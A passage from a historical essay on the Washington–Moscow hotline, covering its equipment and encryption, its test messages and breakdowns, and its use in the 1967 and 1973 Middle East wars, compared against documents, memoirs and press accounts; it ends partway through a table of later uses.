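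The message prints out in Russian at the National Military Command Center, in the basement of the Pentagon. In Koop's account, the crew locks the doors when a real message arrives and takes its orders directly from the president. The officer in charge of the shift, a translator, reads the message once to decide whether the president needs an immediate oral translation over a secure telephone. If it can wait, he sends a rough written translation to the White House and later works with State Department translators on an official one. The White House had no terminal until 1967, when Defense Secretary McNamara discovered that the link ended at the Pentagon during the first crisis in which Moscow used it.

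The reply goes back in English. By 1985, the officer at the Pentagon had to telephone the White House to confirm that a message came from the president before sending it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Line* (1985). A presidential directive that year also required two people at every terminal to take part, so that nobody could send a message by mistake.

### Why text, and whose codes

Gorkin had wanted a telephone, but the negotiators had reasons to prefer text. An interpreter working at speed makes mistakes, and a tired or angry voice can sound like a threat. A leader on the telephone has to give some sort of answer at once, whereas one who receives a page can show it to his advisers first. Text also gives both governments a record of the exact words.

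Each leader writes in his own language, and the receiving government translates the message. In 1962, this would have let Washington's translators check Khrushchev's original Russian when they were unsure of a verb.

There was also a technical reason. In the 1960s it was barely possible to scramble speech well enough for conversations between heads of government, and countries kept the better methods of the following decade secret. The leaders eventually got a telephone line, the Direct Voice Link, which is separate from the hotline. Koop dates it to a 1990 agreement and describes it as a line for routine calls, usually arranged in advance so that interpreters can attend.

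The two governments could encrypt the hotline's text without revealing anything about their other codes. The cipher machines came from a Norwegian factory, and anyone could buy one for about $1,000. The secrecy depended entirely on the key tapes, which could decrypt only hotline messages. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the Soviets insisted on making their own tapes, so each country made the tapes for the messages it sent. Couriers took the American tapes to the American embassy in Moscow, which handed copies to the Soviet terminal, and the Soviets did the same in Washington.

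### Tests and breakdowns

Washington opened the service on 30 August 1963 with "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", which tests every letter and number on the keyboard. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the setting sun. A Soviet diplomat later asked the American secretary of state what the message about the fox meant.

The operators have tested the link around the clock ever since. Washington sends a text on every even hour and Moscow on every odd one, so a fault shows up within a couple of hours. The two sides agreed to keep politics out of the texts. The Pentagon has sent the rules of golf and praise of chili, and Moscow has sent an account of Russian hairstyles in the seventeenth century. American staff reportedly excluded *Winnie-the-Pooh* in case the Soviets took its foolish bear as an insult. The texts are good practice for translators, who can't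 rely on guessing the meaning.

The original cable needed this attention. In 1965 a Danish bulldozer driver reportedly cut it during roadworks near Copenhagen, and a manhole fire in Maryland knocked out one of the circuits. Thacher also lists a Finnish farmer with a plough, a Soviet freighter that ran aground in Denmark, and a thief who took 20 feet of cable without knowing what it was for.

Two-person teams working eight-hour shifts have staffed the Pentagon terminal. In 2013, another 16 civilians, half of them linguists, ran the satellite station at Fort Detrick in Maryland, according to The Moscow Times' *50 Years Later, U.S.-Moscow Hotline Still Relevant* (2013). They wrote to their Russian counterparts every day, and the station's manager described the replies as very flowery: "Dear esteemed colleague, greetings. Welcome to the shift."

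### Satellites, fax and e-mail

The two governments have replaced the equipment three times, apart from smaller changes such as new teleprinters in 1980.

| Agreed or begun | In service | Main equipment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | August 1963 | Teleprinters, with a cable and a backup radio circuit | 66 words a minute |
| 1971 | January 1978 | Two satellite circuits, one from each country, with the cable as backup | Fewer breakdowns, at the same speed |
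| 1984 | Mid-1980s, alone from 1988 | Fax machines | A page in under a minute, including maps and photographs |
| 2007 | January 2008 | Computer network with e-mail, and chat for the operators | Almost instant |

The satellites let messages bypass the countries along the cable, where farmers and bulldozers could damage it. Thacher gives the reliability of the new system as 99.9 per cent. With fax, a government trying to explain a stray submarine could now send a chart with its position marked, and the receiver's own forces could check it.

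Adding fax machines was a modest upgrade that used ordinary commercial models, but it took more than a year to negotiate. A State Department source told the Associated Press that the Soviets kept asking for more advanced technology than a hotline needed, and American negotiators had to keep checking with their security experts. Since 2008 transmission has been nearly instant, so almost all the delay in an exchange comes from people writing, translating and deciding.

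### Allies, and a link that might not survive

The link still had critics after it began operating. The 1964 Republican platform complained that Kennedy's administration had opened a hot line "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend", and claimed that this had alienated allies. IEEE-USA InSight (2018) sums up the platform as a charge that the Democrats were soft on communism.

The CIA analysts had expected some allies to be uneasy but thought that consulting NATO beforehand would probably prevent serious trouble. The British, at least, had supported the idea since the Americans first proposed it, and their main complaint in 1963 was being left out. The platform's comparison was also odd, because Kennedy could already telephone Macmillan, and the Soviets were the ones who might mistake an American accident for an attack.

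Desmond Ball raised an objection in 1991 that is harder to answer: the link would not survive a nuclear exchange. Its main American terminal was in the Pentagon, an obvious target. The satellite circuits ran through a few fixed ground stations, and ordinary commercial lines carried the messages from there. Thacher, an army colonel, had reached much the same view a year earlier and called the existing systems "strictly pre-attack". He proposed shielding the equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, putting dedicated satellites in orbits too high for existing weapons to reach, and keeping shortwave radios at scattered sites as a backup. The governments had switched off the link's only radio circuit when the satellites came into service.

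As a precaution, a backup terminal sits inside Raven Rock Mountain, the Pentagon's alternative command post, and since the 1980s presidents have been able to add others at secret locations. If the link's main purpose is to prevent a war, it doesn't need to survive one, but a link destroyed in a war could not help limit or end it. The 2008 network moves messages faster but still depends on fixed stations such as Fort Detrick, so at least part of Ball's objection probably stands.

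## The June 1967 Arab–Israeli war

Israel attacked Egypt's airfields on the morning of 5 June 1967, and within six days it had defeated the armies of Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria and took their side at the United Nations. The United States described itself as neutral but was much closer to Israel. In 1957 it had committed itself to free passage through the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt declared the strait closed on 22 May 1967, and President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about it on 28 May. Johnson did not send the message over the hotline, which Miller notes stayed unused through the weeks of mounting pressure before the war.

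### The first real message

Some lists of the hotline's uses begin with Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but most begin with 5 June 1967. According to the State Department's *217. Editorial Note*, Kosygin's message that morning was the first substantive one since the link opened. The two dates need not conflict, because the link already carried hourly tests and, according to the website *The Liberty Incident*, annual New Year's greetings, and it may also have carried some word about the assassination. If a "use" means one leader writing to the other about a crisis, the first was in 1967.

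The Americans behaved as if they had never used the hotline before. At 7:57 a.m. Washington time, McNamara telephoned Johnson to say that Kosygin was "allegedly" at the other end and wanted to know whether the president was in the room with the equipment. Johnson said he could be there in ten minutes and asked what the Russians would want to do then. "I don't know. I don't know," McNamara replied. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of the official American record, contains the call and all the messages.

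Kosygin's message called for "the immediate cessation of the military conflict" and asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel. While Johnson was on his way to the Situation Room, the White House sent Moscow a copy of a message that Rusk had already telegraphed for delivery to Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. The copy took 18 minutes. The original had left Washington at 5:25 a.m., and the embassy's report that Gromyko had received it did not arrive until 9:34.

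The link quickly caused a small misunderstanding. The American operators had asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address the premier, and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Davis's *245. Memorandum of Conversation* records the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington advising Johnson during the war. Thompson recalled that the Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them by using that form of address, and that Dobrynin, who happened to be at the Moscow end, guessed what had happened.

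Johnson sent his own reply at 8:57. He welcomed Kosygin's message, promised to support a ceasefire in the Security Council and said he would use all his influence to end the fighting. He did not yet know for certain who had started it. Rusk had told him before dawn that the Israelis had "probably kicked this off", but Israel claimed to be answering an Egyptian advance, and the CIA did not conclude that Israel had fired first until later in the day. Rusk had advised contacting Moscow without waiting to find out, which was sensible because an offer to work for a ceasefire was good whoever had fired first.

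The two sides had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, nine from Kosygin and eleven from Washington. The operators noted times on most of them, so readers can follow each Soviet message from Moscow to Johnson and back. All times are Washington time.

| Date | Kosygin's message sent | Reached Washington | Reached Johnson | Next reply to it sent by Johnson | Sending to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
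| 5 June | 7:47 a.m. | 7:59 a.m. | 8:15 a.m. | 8:57 a.m. | 1 h 10 min |
| 6 June | 5:34 a.m. | 5:43 a.m. | 5:50 a.m. | 10:21 a.m. | 4 h 47 min |
| 6 June | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 p.m. | 6:15 p.m. | 8:23 p.m. | 2 h 16 min |
| 7 June | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 a.m. | 8:34 a.m. | 11:18 a.m. | 3 h |
| 8 June | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 a.m. | 10:31 a.m. | 12:01 p.m. | 2 h 13 min |
| 8 June | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | 3:58 p.m. | 3 h 38 min |
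| 10 June | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 9:39 a.m. | 51 min |
| 10 June | 9:44 a.m. | 9:52 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 10:58 a.m. | 1 h 14 min |
| 10 June | 11:31 a.m. | 11:34 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | 11:58 a.m. | 27 min |

Kosygin's messages typically reached Johnson in about 15 minutes, whereas Khrushchev's long letter of 1962 had taken nearly half a day. On 5 and 8 June, Johnson replied before the translators had finished the official translation. Most of the remaining delay came from deliberation. Bundy, whom Johnson had called back to help, remembered the meetings as "pretty frenetic, with drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts".

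### A ceasefire without a withdrawal

Early on 6 June Kosygin asked Johnson to support a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops behind the armistice line, which would have required Israel to give up the territory it had just taken. Johnson responded favorably and recommended a draft resolution by Arthur Goldberg, his ambassador to the United Nations, that called for an immediate ceasefire and "prompt withdrawal".

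Moscow then sent no hotline messages for nearly eight hours. In New York, the Soviet ambassador, Fedorenko, spent the afternoon objecting to phrases in Goldberg's draft that might have reopened the Strait of Tiran. As the Arab armies fell back, he accepted a much shorter resolution that asked only for a ceasefire, as a first step. Shortly after six in the evening, Kosygin wrote that he had considered Johnson's proposals and sent Fedorenko instructions. He still expected the resolution to include a withdrawal. According to Thompson, Fedorenko had agreed "to a resolution Kosygin now wanted to get away from".

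The Americans in the Situation Room were surprised and elated. Thompson thought they would probably have accepted the version with a withdrawal, but they all agreed to take advantage of what Fedorenko had done. The Security Council passed the short text unanimously, and at 8:23 Johnson politely told Kosygin it had passed.

Thompson put this down to a Soviet communications problem. A White House memorandum written that afternoon also said that the Russians had slower and more distant communications, and that every hour of delay helped Israel. The delay came from Moscow, which was slow to decide and to keep its own ambassador up to date, and not from the hotline, which carried Kosygin's evening message in three minutes. Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson at four o'clock that a simple ceasefire might be the best answer "if the Israelis go fast enough". Both leaders wanted the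 war to end, but they were also bargaining over how it ended, and Johnson, whose government moved faster, did better.

Johnson's message that morning had also addressed Cairo's false claim that American carrier aircraft had joined the Israeli attacks. Crowds had begun attacking American embassies. "I know you are not responsible for Cairo," Johnson wrote, but he pointed out that Kosygin knew where the carriers were and asked him to correct the Egyptians. The denial was easy to believe because Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers since 2 June. Even so, Johnson was still asking Kosygin on 10 June to state the facts in public. Kosygin may well have believed him but seen no advantage in embarrassing Nasser.

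On 7 June Kosygin and Johnson mostly passed on complaints. Kosygin wrote that Israel was ignoring the ceasefire resolution and that the Security Council should meet again. Johnson agreed to a meeting, but answered that Israel had said it would accept a ceasefire and that the Arab ambassadors, except possibly Jordan's, had not. The next morning Kosygin again demanded an Israeli withdrawal, in a message that reached the Pentagon while Washington was busy with another matter.

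### The attack on the USS *Liberty*

At about 8 a.m. Washington time on 8 June, Israeli jets strafed the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and Israeli boats then torpedoed the ship. The evening before, the Joint Chiefs had ordered the ship to stay 100 miles from the coast, but the order never reached it. The Pentagon learned of the attack at 9:11, but not who was responsible. The commander of the Sixth Fleet, the American fleet in the Mediterranean, declared the attackers hostile and told two carriers to send armed aircraft.

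American carrier planes were flying towards the Egyptian coast while Soviet ships watched the carriers. This was obviously dangerous because the Egyptian government had been falsely claiming for two days that American carrier planes were bombing Egypt.

Foy Kohler, who had been ambassador in Moscow during the Cuban crisis and was now a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington at 10:15. He said that eight aircraft were going to investigate an attack on an American ship and had no other purpose. Israel's apology arrived by telegram from Tel Aviv at 10:45, and at 11:00 Kohler called the embassy again to say that the Israelis had carried out the attack. At about the same time, Johnson approved a message to Kosygin, which left at 11:17 and arrived seven minutes later. In it, he told Kosygin that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight of aircraft"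 and asked him to make sure the "proper parties" knew.

Within an hour of receiving the message, Kosygin replied that he had passed it to Nasser. Egypt had broken off relations with the United States two days earlier, so Johnson was using the hotline to reach the Egyptian government through its patron, the Soviet Union. The reply referred to a "Liberty Type Ship", and Kohler had to explain to the Soviet embassy that *Liberty* was the ship's name. That afternoon Johnson thanked Kosygin and told him that ten men had died, the known toll at the time.

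Thompson considered this a very successful use of the hotline and said it made a big impression on the Russians. Rostow told Johnson the same day that the link had been created partly "to avoid misinterpretation of military moves and incidents during an intense crisis". This exchange is the best recorded example of the hotline working as its designers intended. The sender explained his own forces' movements, the receiver answered, and crews on Soviet ships could see for themselves whether the planes attacked anyone.

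Johnson's message said the planes were going to investigate, but the pilots also had permission to use force, "including destruction", to protect the ship. According to the Jewish Virtual Library documents, the fleet's commander had already ordered "Recall all strikes" at 10:40, more than half an hour before the message went out. These inaccuracies did no harm because the message was right about what mattered to Moscow, that the planes were not going to attack Egypt.

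The American documents do not show that the Russians were about to misread the flight. Kohler had told their embassy about it an hour earlier, and a fleet that turned its planes round would have looked fairly harmless anyway. The hotline was still useful because it let the president tell Kosygin directly. The claim that it prevented a misreading, though, is a reasonable guess about what would otherwise have happened in Moscow.

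### The threat of 10 June

Johnson sent one more message at 12:01 p.m. on 8 June, saying he doubted that the United States alone could persuade both sides to stop. Neither leader wrote on 9 June. By then Egypt had accepted a ceasefire and Israel had shifted its attack to Syria, sending troops up to the heights from which Syrian guns had been shelling Israeli villages. Rusk told the Israelis that night that they had to carry out their ceasefire on the ground. At about 3 a.m. on 10 June, Washington received an assurance that Israel hoped to stop within a few hours.

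Kosygin's message of 8:48 that morning was unlike the others. He wrote that the Security Council's resolutions had proved useless and that a "very crucial moment" had arrived. If the fighting did not stop "in the next few hours", the Soviet Union would take an "independent decision", and its actions "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". He proposed that Johnson demand an unconditional halt from Israel. The Soviet Union would warn Israel too, and if Israel did not comply, "necessary actions will be taken, including military".

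Thompson checked the Russian text and confirmed that it contained the words "including military." In *244. Memorandum for the Record*, Saunders recorded the recollection of Richard Helms, the CIA director, that for the first couple of hours people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting. Some advisers wondered whether the Russians were testing them, in which case too polite an answer might look like backing down. Thompson worried that Moscow might suspect the Americans of wanting to bring down the Syrian government.

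Johnson replied at 9:39 without making threats of his own. He described the pressure he had put on Israel and the assurance he had received in the night, and added that the Israelis now believed the firing had stopped. He wrote that he had no means of reaching the Syrians and hoped Kosygin was making similar appeals to them.

Kosygin's next message left Moscow five minutes later. He wrote that Johnson's information "is not borne out". He said that Moscow had "constant and uninterrupted communications with Damascus", and that Israel was attacking towards the city with aircraft, artillery and tanks. He suggested that the American embassy in Syria, if there was one, could confirm this. The United States had no embassy there because Syria had also broken off relations, so Helms was trying to get news through friendly countries that still had diplomats in Damascus.

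Most people in the Situation Room suspected that Kosygin was right about the offensive. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, had left to see the Israeli ambassador and asked him whether the report that the fighting had ceased was correct. Katzenbach said it "had better be", or American credibility with the Russians would suffer. The ambassador denied any move on Damascus but said that Israel had been occupying the high ground. So the fighting had continued after Johnson reported that it was stopping, but Kosygin had probably exaggerated the threat to Damascus. Kosygin's last message of the day placed the fighting around Kuneitra, a town on the Golan Heights well short of Damascus.

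Meanwhile the Americans had also sent Moscow a signal by moving the Sixth Fleet, which Johnson never mentioned in his messages to Kosygin. While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara asked whether the fleet should turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. Thompson and Helms agreed that it should, and Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the turn to Moscow at once. When Johnson came back he said, "Yes, go ahead and do it," and McNamara gave the order over a secure telephone. The written order, timed at 11:22 a.m., described the move as "precautionary only". The carriers were to proceed at moderate speed and stay west of a line some 250 kilometres from the Syrian coast.

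At 10:58 Johnson wrote that he had "categorical assurances" that Israel was not advancing on Damascus, and he asked Kosygin to confirm that he was pressing the Syrians. The most useful part of the message came from television coverage of the Security Council meeting in New York, where members heard that Israel would accept whatever ceasefire arrangements General Odd Bull, the chief United Nations observer, proposed. Bundy put this into a paragraph for Kosygin. By 11:31 Kosygin was writing about what should follow "if today all military actions are concluded", and at 11:58 Johnson replied that the fighting appeared to be ending.

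Miller thinks that the hotline intensified the crisis at this one critical moment, and in a sense it clearly did. Kosygin's threat reached Johnson in 17 minutes. If it had travelled as slowly as Khrushchev's letter in 1962, it would have arrived in the evening, after the fighting it was about had died down. The hotline also let Kosygin find out within minutes that Johnson had passed on bad information, which cannot have made him trust Johnson more.

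But delivering the threat more slowly would not have been safe either. Kosygin had given the Israelis a few hours, and without the hotline he would have spent them deciding what to do based on reports from Damascus, with no answer from Johnson. Instead, he got a calm reply in under an hour and did not repeat the threat. The hotline carried his words in minutes but gave no clue to his tone. Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, also warned an American colleague at the Security Council that day that the situation could lead to military measures and a confrontation neither country wanted. The American thought he sounded worried rather than threatening, which would have been very helpful to know in the Situation Room, but the telegram saying so did not reach Washington until 3:41 p.m.

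The evidence that the hotline helped end the fighting is weaker. Israel stopped partly because it had taken the Golan Heights and, as Miller says, was ready to stop. American pressure may have made it stop sooner. Kosygin's threat gave Katzenbach something urgent to say, though Rusk had said much the same the night before. Kosygin had dropped the threat by 9:44, and the documents do not establish whether the fleet had turned by then.

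### McNamara's version and the documents

Miller quotes a more dramatic account that McNamara gave later, in which Kosygin told Johnson, in effect, "if you want war, you will get war", and Johnson, convinced that he had to be tough, sent the fleet close to the Syrian coast. Kosygin's actual message was alarming, but it threatened force against Israel and presented a clash with the United States as a catastrophe to be avoided. Helms remembered McNamara himself suggesting the fleet movement, and the written order kept the ships well away from Syria.

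The story that McNamara learned only during this crisis that the hotline ended at the Pentagon is also doubtful. In the recorded call on the morning of 5 June, he told Johnson, "you also have a hook-up over in the Situation Room". The story can be true only if someone had connected the Situation Room to the hotline before that call.

Press coverage was no more accurate. JTA's *Readers Digest Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ* summarised a magazine article, which said that the Russians came close to saying they would risk nuclear war, that the line then went unused until 10 June, and that Johnson sent the fleet after Kosygin's third message that day. But the leaders wrote to each other on 6, 7 and 8 June, and the written order to the fleet came nine minutes before Kosygin's third message. Memoirs and magazines make the hotline seem much more frightening than the messages suggest it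 was.

### Other people's armies

Neither Johnson nor Kosygin commanded the armies that were fighting. Johnson could press Israel, and Kosygin could press Egypt and Syria, but Israel had gone to war against American advice, and Syria had at first refused a ceasefire that Moscow had voted for. Before Johnson could answer a question from Kosygin about an Israeli tank column, Washington had to ask Tel Aviv, which was a party to the fighting. Kosygin depended on Damascus in the same way. According to the Israelis, Syria was also keeping United Nations observers off its side of the line, so there was no neutral witness to check the two sides' accounts.

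This largely explains why the hotline worked better on 8 June than two days later. Over the *Liberty*, Johnson was writing about his own planes, and even with some details wrong he could promise that they would not attack Egypt. On 10 June he was vouching for Israel. The hotline linked only two governments, each in firm control of its own nuclear weapons, but that was not quite enough because the immediate danger came from other countries' armies. A Soviet official at the United Nations, Fochine, told an American diplomat that day that he thought the situation was more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, and that both countries could be drawn in by "people over whose activities we did not have full control".

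## The October 1973 war and other uses up to 2003

Johnson and Kosygin had relied on the hotline in June 1967. During the next Arab–Israeli war, in October 1973, their successors used it the day before the most dangerous night and again two days after. On the night itself, when the United States put its forces on alert worldwide, the two governments communicated through the Soviet embassy in Washington.

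Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Within about two weeks, Israeli troops had crossed the Suez Canal and were close to cutting off Egypt's Third Army on the east bank. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state and national security adviser, flew to Moscow and agreed on a ceasefire with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet general secretary. It took effect on 22 October.

Kissinger stopped in Tel Aviv on his way home. According to an American document described in *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), he told Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, that there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if her forces moved that night while he was flying. Israel then sent large forces across the canal and surrounded the Third Army. Kremlin insiders said Brezhnev began to suspect that Kissinger had made a secret deal with the Israelis.

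### Which messages went by the hotline

Confusion over whether Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon used the hotline in this war began during the crisis, and many accounts say simply that they did. On 25 October both men cancelled public appearances within 15 minutes of each other, and people in Washington guessed that they had been in touch over the "hot line", according to a news report reprinted in Dawn's *Hot line activated*.

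The table lists the main messages between the two leaders, with times given in Washington time. Burr is the source for most of the routes, and the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* is the source for the times on 26 and 27 October. In *Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, says he delivered the first letter himself.

| Date | Message | Time | Route |
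|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Oct | Brezhnev welcomes Kissinger's visit | Not given | Dobrynin, by hand to the White House |
| 23 Oct | Brezhnev protests that Israel has broken the ceasefire | 12:36 p.m. | Hotline |
| 23 Oct | Nixon replies | 1:10 p.m. | Hotline |
| 23 Oct | Brezhnev writes again | Afternoon | Hotline |
| 24 Oct | Brezhnev says that Israel is still attacking | Morning | Dobrynin, who read it to Kissinger |
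| 24 Oct | Nixon passes on Israeli assurances | 1 p.m. | Soviet embassy |
| 24 Oct | Brezhnev proposes a joint force and raises the possibility of acting alone | 10 p.m. | Dobrynin, who dictated it to Kissinger by telephone |
| 25 Oct | A reply in Nixon's name rejects the joint force | 5:40 a.m. | Soviet embassy |
| 25 Oct | Brezhnev says he has sent 70 observers | 3:40 p.m. | Dobrynin, through Kissinger |
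| 26 Oct | Brezhnev writes about the trapped Egyptian army | From shortly after 9 p.m. | Hotline |
| 27 Oct | Nixon replies | 1 a.m. | Hotline |

All the known hotline messages of 20–25 October date from a single afternoon. Brezhnev had already sent Kissinger the same complaint at 10:40 that morning, when a Soviet diplomat read it to him over the telephone. Repeating it to Nixon on the hotline made it more urgent. Brezhnev may also have been trying to bypass Kissinger, though Burr thinks Kissinger probably wrote Nixon's answer.

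Brezhnev wrote in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, "Why this treachery was allowed by Israel is more obvious to you." He vouched for the Arabs and asked for a speedy response. Nixon replied in 34 minutes, faster than all but one of Johnson's replies in 1967. He wrote that he understood the Egyptians had violated the ceasefire, and that he had insisted that Israel stop fighting.

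The answer came quickly, but it was a poor one. Burr writes that Kissinger understood that the Israelis were the ones on the offensive. Kissinger did telephone the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, to demand a halt. But he also told Dinitz that afternoon that the United States would not press Israel to return to the ceasefire lines, according to an Israeli cable quoted in William Quandt's *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2023). In the same cable, Kissinger remarks that he would be fired if anyone knew how intimate he and the Israelis were. Quandt, who was then on the National Security Council staff, takes this to mean that Nixon did not know what Kissinger was telling them.

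If Quandt is right, Nixon's message could have been sincere and still misleading, because Kissinger, who probably drafted it, was taking a softer line with Israel in private. Brezhnev had no way of knowing this. At a staff meeting later that afternoon, Kissinger called the trouble over the ceasefire a "little flap" and did not mention that Brezhnev had used the hotline.

### The alert

On 24 October President Anwar Sadat of Egypt publicly asked for American and Soviet troops or observers to enforce the ceasefire. Kissinger did not want Soviet troops in Egypt. Early that evening Dobrynin told him that Moscow would support the idea at the United Nations. Kissinger answered that if the Soviets wanted a confrontation, "we will have to have one".

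Just before ten o'clock Dobrynin telephoned again and dictated a letter that his embassy had just received, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*. Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together, at once. If Nixon would not agree, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He wanted an immediate and clear reply. The American copy, taken down by telephone, misdates two of that week's Security Council resolutions to August.

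Nixon did not read the letter that night. The Watergate scandal was overwhelming him, and the House Judiciary Committee had just begun impeachment proceedings. Kissinger thought Nixon's troubles explained the letter. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," he told Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, at 10:20.

Kissinger then met the defence secretary, the military chiefs and other senior officials until the early morning. The Soviet airlift of supplies to Egypt had paused, and they wrongly took this as a sign that Moscow was preparing to move troops. At 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American commands to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness, which Burr describes as the highest peacetime alert for nuclear-armed units. When the officials heard that some East German units were on alert and that transport planes were preparing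 to fly to Egypt from Budapest, they also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

Washington did not tell Moscow about the alert. During the first half of the night, Kissinger and his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, telephoned Dobrynin almost every hour to ask that the Soviet Union do nothing until Nixon's reply arrived, but they never mentioned the alert. The reply reached the embassy at 5:40 a.m., six hours after the alert order, and did not mention it either. This account comes from a complaint Dobrynin made to Haig the next day (Dobrynin, in *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig*), but the American side does not contradict it. The National Security Archive's notes on Kissinger's telephone transcripts also say that he put the forces on alert without warning the Soviets.

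The embassy heard the news on American radio, which quoted Pentagon sources. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin suggested that Moscow formally request an explanation under the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev had signed four months earlier.

In 1961, CIA analysts recommended that an alarmed president explain his precautions to the Soviet leader. In 1973 the Americans took precautions without explaining them, although they were on the telephone to the Soviet ambassador for much of the night.

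### How the crisis ended

The reply went out in Nixon's name before he had seen it. It rejected a joint force, warned that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences" and offered to add a few American and Soviet non-combat personnel to the United Nations observers.

A few hours later, officials in the White House Situation Room had another scare when they read an intercepted Soviet message that seemed to say troops were on their way to Cairo. Kissinger immediately contacted Dobrynin, who told him that they were a small group of ceasefire observers. Quandt, who tells the story, calls it a brief moment of alarm. Although the hotline played no part, the exchange is a good example of what a crisis channel is for. One side saw something ambiguous, asked about it and got a prompt answer that turned out to be true.

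Early that afternoon the Security Council called for a complete ceasefire and created a United Nations force to oversee it. Brezhnev's answer arrived at 3:40. He disputed the American claim that Israel had stopped, saying its aircraft had been bombing the city of Ismailia when Nixon's letter reached him. But he had sent only 70 observers, and he was willing to have them work with American ones. He did not mention DEFCON 3. Kissinger was visibly satisfied and said he had hoped for such a reaction but had not been completely sure of it (Dobrynin, *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*).

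The alert therefore appears to have succeeded, but Moscow may never have planned to intervene. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who followed the Politburo's discussions, later said that no one there intended to send forces to the Middle East or expected an American military response. Brezhnev himself had added the sentence about acting alone, hoping to make Washington restrain Israel. The Nixon Foundation, which looks after the president's legacy, presents the alert as a success, saying that words had not been enough and the administration had to show its commitment through action.

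Kissinger could not have known this at the time, which is his best defence, but his accounts vary. On 25 October he told a Chinese diplomat that Brezhnev had been bluffing, but years later he said he had not seen it as a bluff and could not have run the risk in any case. Quandt, who did think it was a bluff, considers the American steps highly risky in retrospect. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, blames bad crisis management rather than any Soviet plan to undermine American influence.

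Moscow and Washington used the hotline again late on 26 October to discuss food and medicine. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to ask Israel about supplies for the trapped army, including blood for the wounded, and to try to get an answer by late afternoon.

### Why the leaders' link was not the main channel

Part of the explanation is convenience. Kissinger and Dobrynin had dealt with each other privately for years and could speak in English at any hour. Their telephone calls were probably also quicker than the hotline. Brezhnev's message of 26 October began to arrive shortly after 9 p.m., according to Kissinger's memoirs, but the Situation Room did not record receiving it until 11:35. The embassy had been the slow route in 1962, but by 1973 a good telephone and an ambassador whom the Americans knew well had changed that.

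Brezhnev waited 34 minutes for an American reply on 23 October and seven hours and forty minutes for one on the night of the alert. Most of the second delay was deliberate rather than a result of the channel's speed, since Kissinger wanted time to consult his colleagues and get the forces moving.

The hotline was also designed for a leader at each end. Nixon later wrote that he had asked Kissinger and Haig to plan a firm response and had considered a military alert, but Burr and Quandt agree that he took no direct part in the meeting. If Washington had used the hotline that night, Brezhnev would have received a message written by a committee in the president's name. The embassy route at least made it fairly clear to Brezhnev that he was dealing with Kissinger.

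Above all, Kissinger did not want to reassure the Soviets. He wrote in his memoirs that he had to reject the proposal in a way that shocked them into giving up unilateral action. An explanation might have softened the shock. He also believed that he could keep the alert out of the newspapers, and presumably expected Soviet intelligence to notice it. Haig told Dobrynin that both countries had done such things before without publicity, and that the people who needed to know had known. That method depends on the other side's intelligence officers drawing the right conclusion, and nobody corrects them if they don't.

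Kissinger seems to have had second thoughts about the alert, or at least to have told the Russians so. In another record with the same title as the one above, dated 4 November, Dobrynin reports that Kissinger called the hasty alert a "significant mistake" and said it would have been better for the president to share his concerns with Brezhnev first, through the usual channels or the "direct line". These words appear only in the Soviet record, and Kissinger had reason to sound sorry because he was trying to repair relations. According to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US President R. Nixon*, Nixon had told him privately a few days earlier that perhaps the Americans "got a little carried away".

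The hotline would probably have added little. Kissinger could have told Dobrynin about the alert during any of the hourly calls, and he chose not to.

The other difficulty was the number of governments involved. Quandt contrasts 1973 with the Cuban crisis, which had essentially two key parties. In 1973 Egypt, Israel and Syria all made decisions that neither superpower controlled. Some of them also knew what the superpowers' messages said. Kissinger told Dobrynin on 30 October that, according to an Egyptian envoy, Cairo knew of practically everything Brezhnev wrote to Nixon about the Middle East. The threat in Brezhnev's letter had helped to put American nuclear forces on alert, and Kissinger now blamed himself for not seeing that its harsh tone had apparently been meant more for Sadat than for Nixon. America's allies learned of the alert too late to be consulted, and their ambassadors complained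 at NATO the next day.

### The other uses

The remaining crises on the usual lists are much less well documented.

| Crisis | Reported use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan war, 1971 | An American message to put pressure on Moscow | The memoir of one of the men who drafted it |
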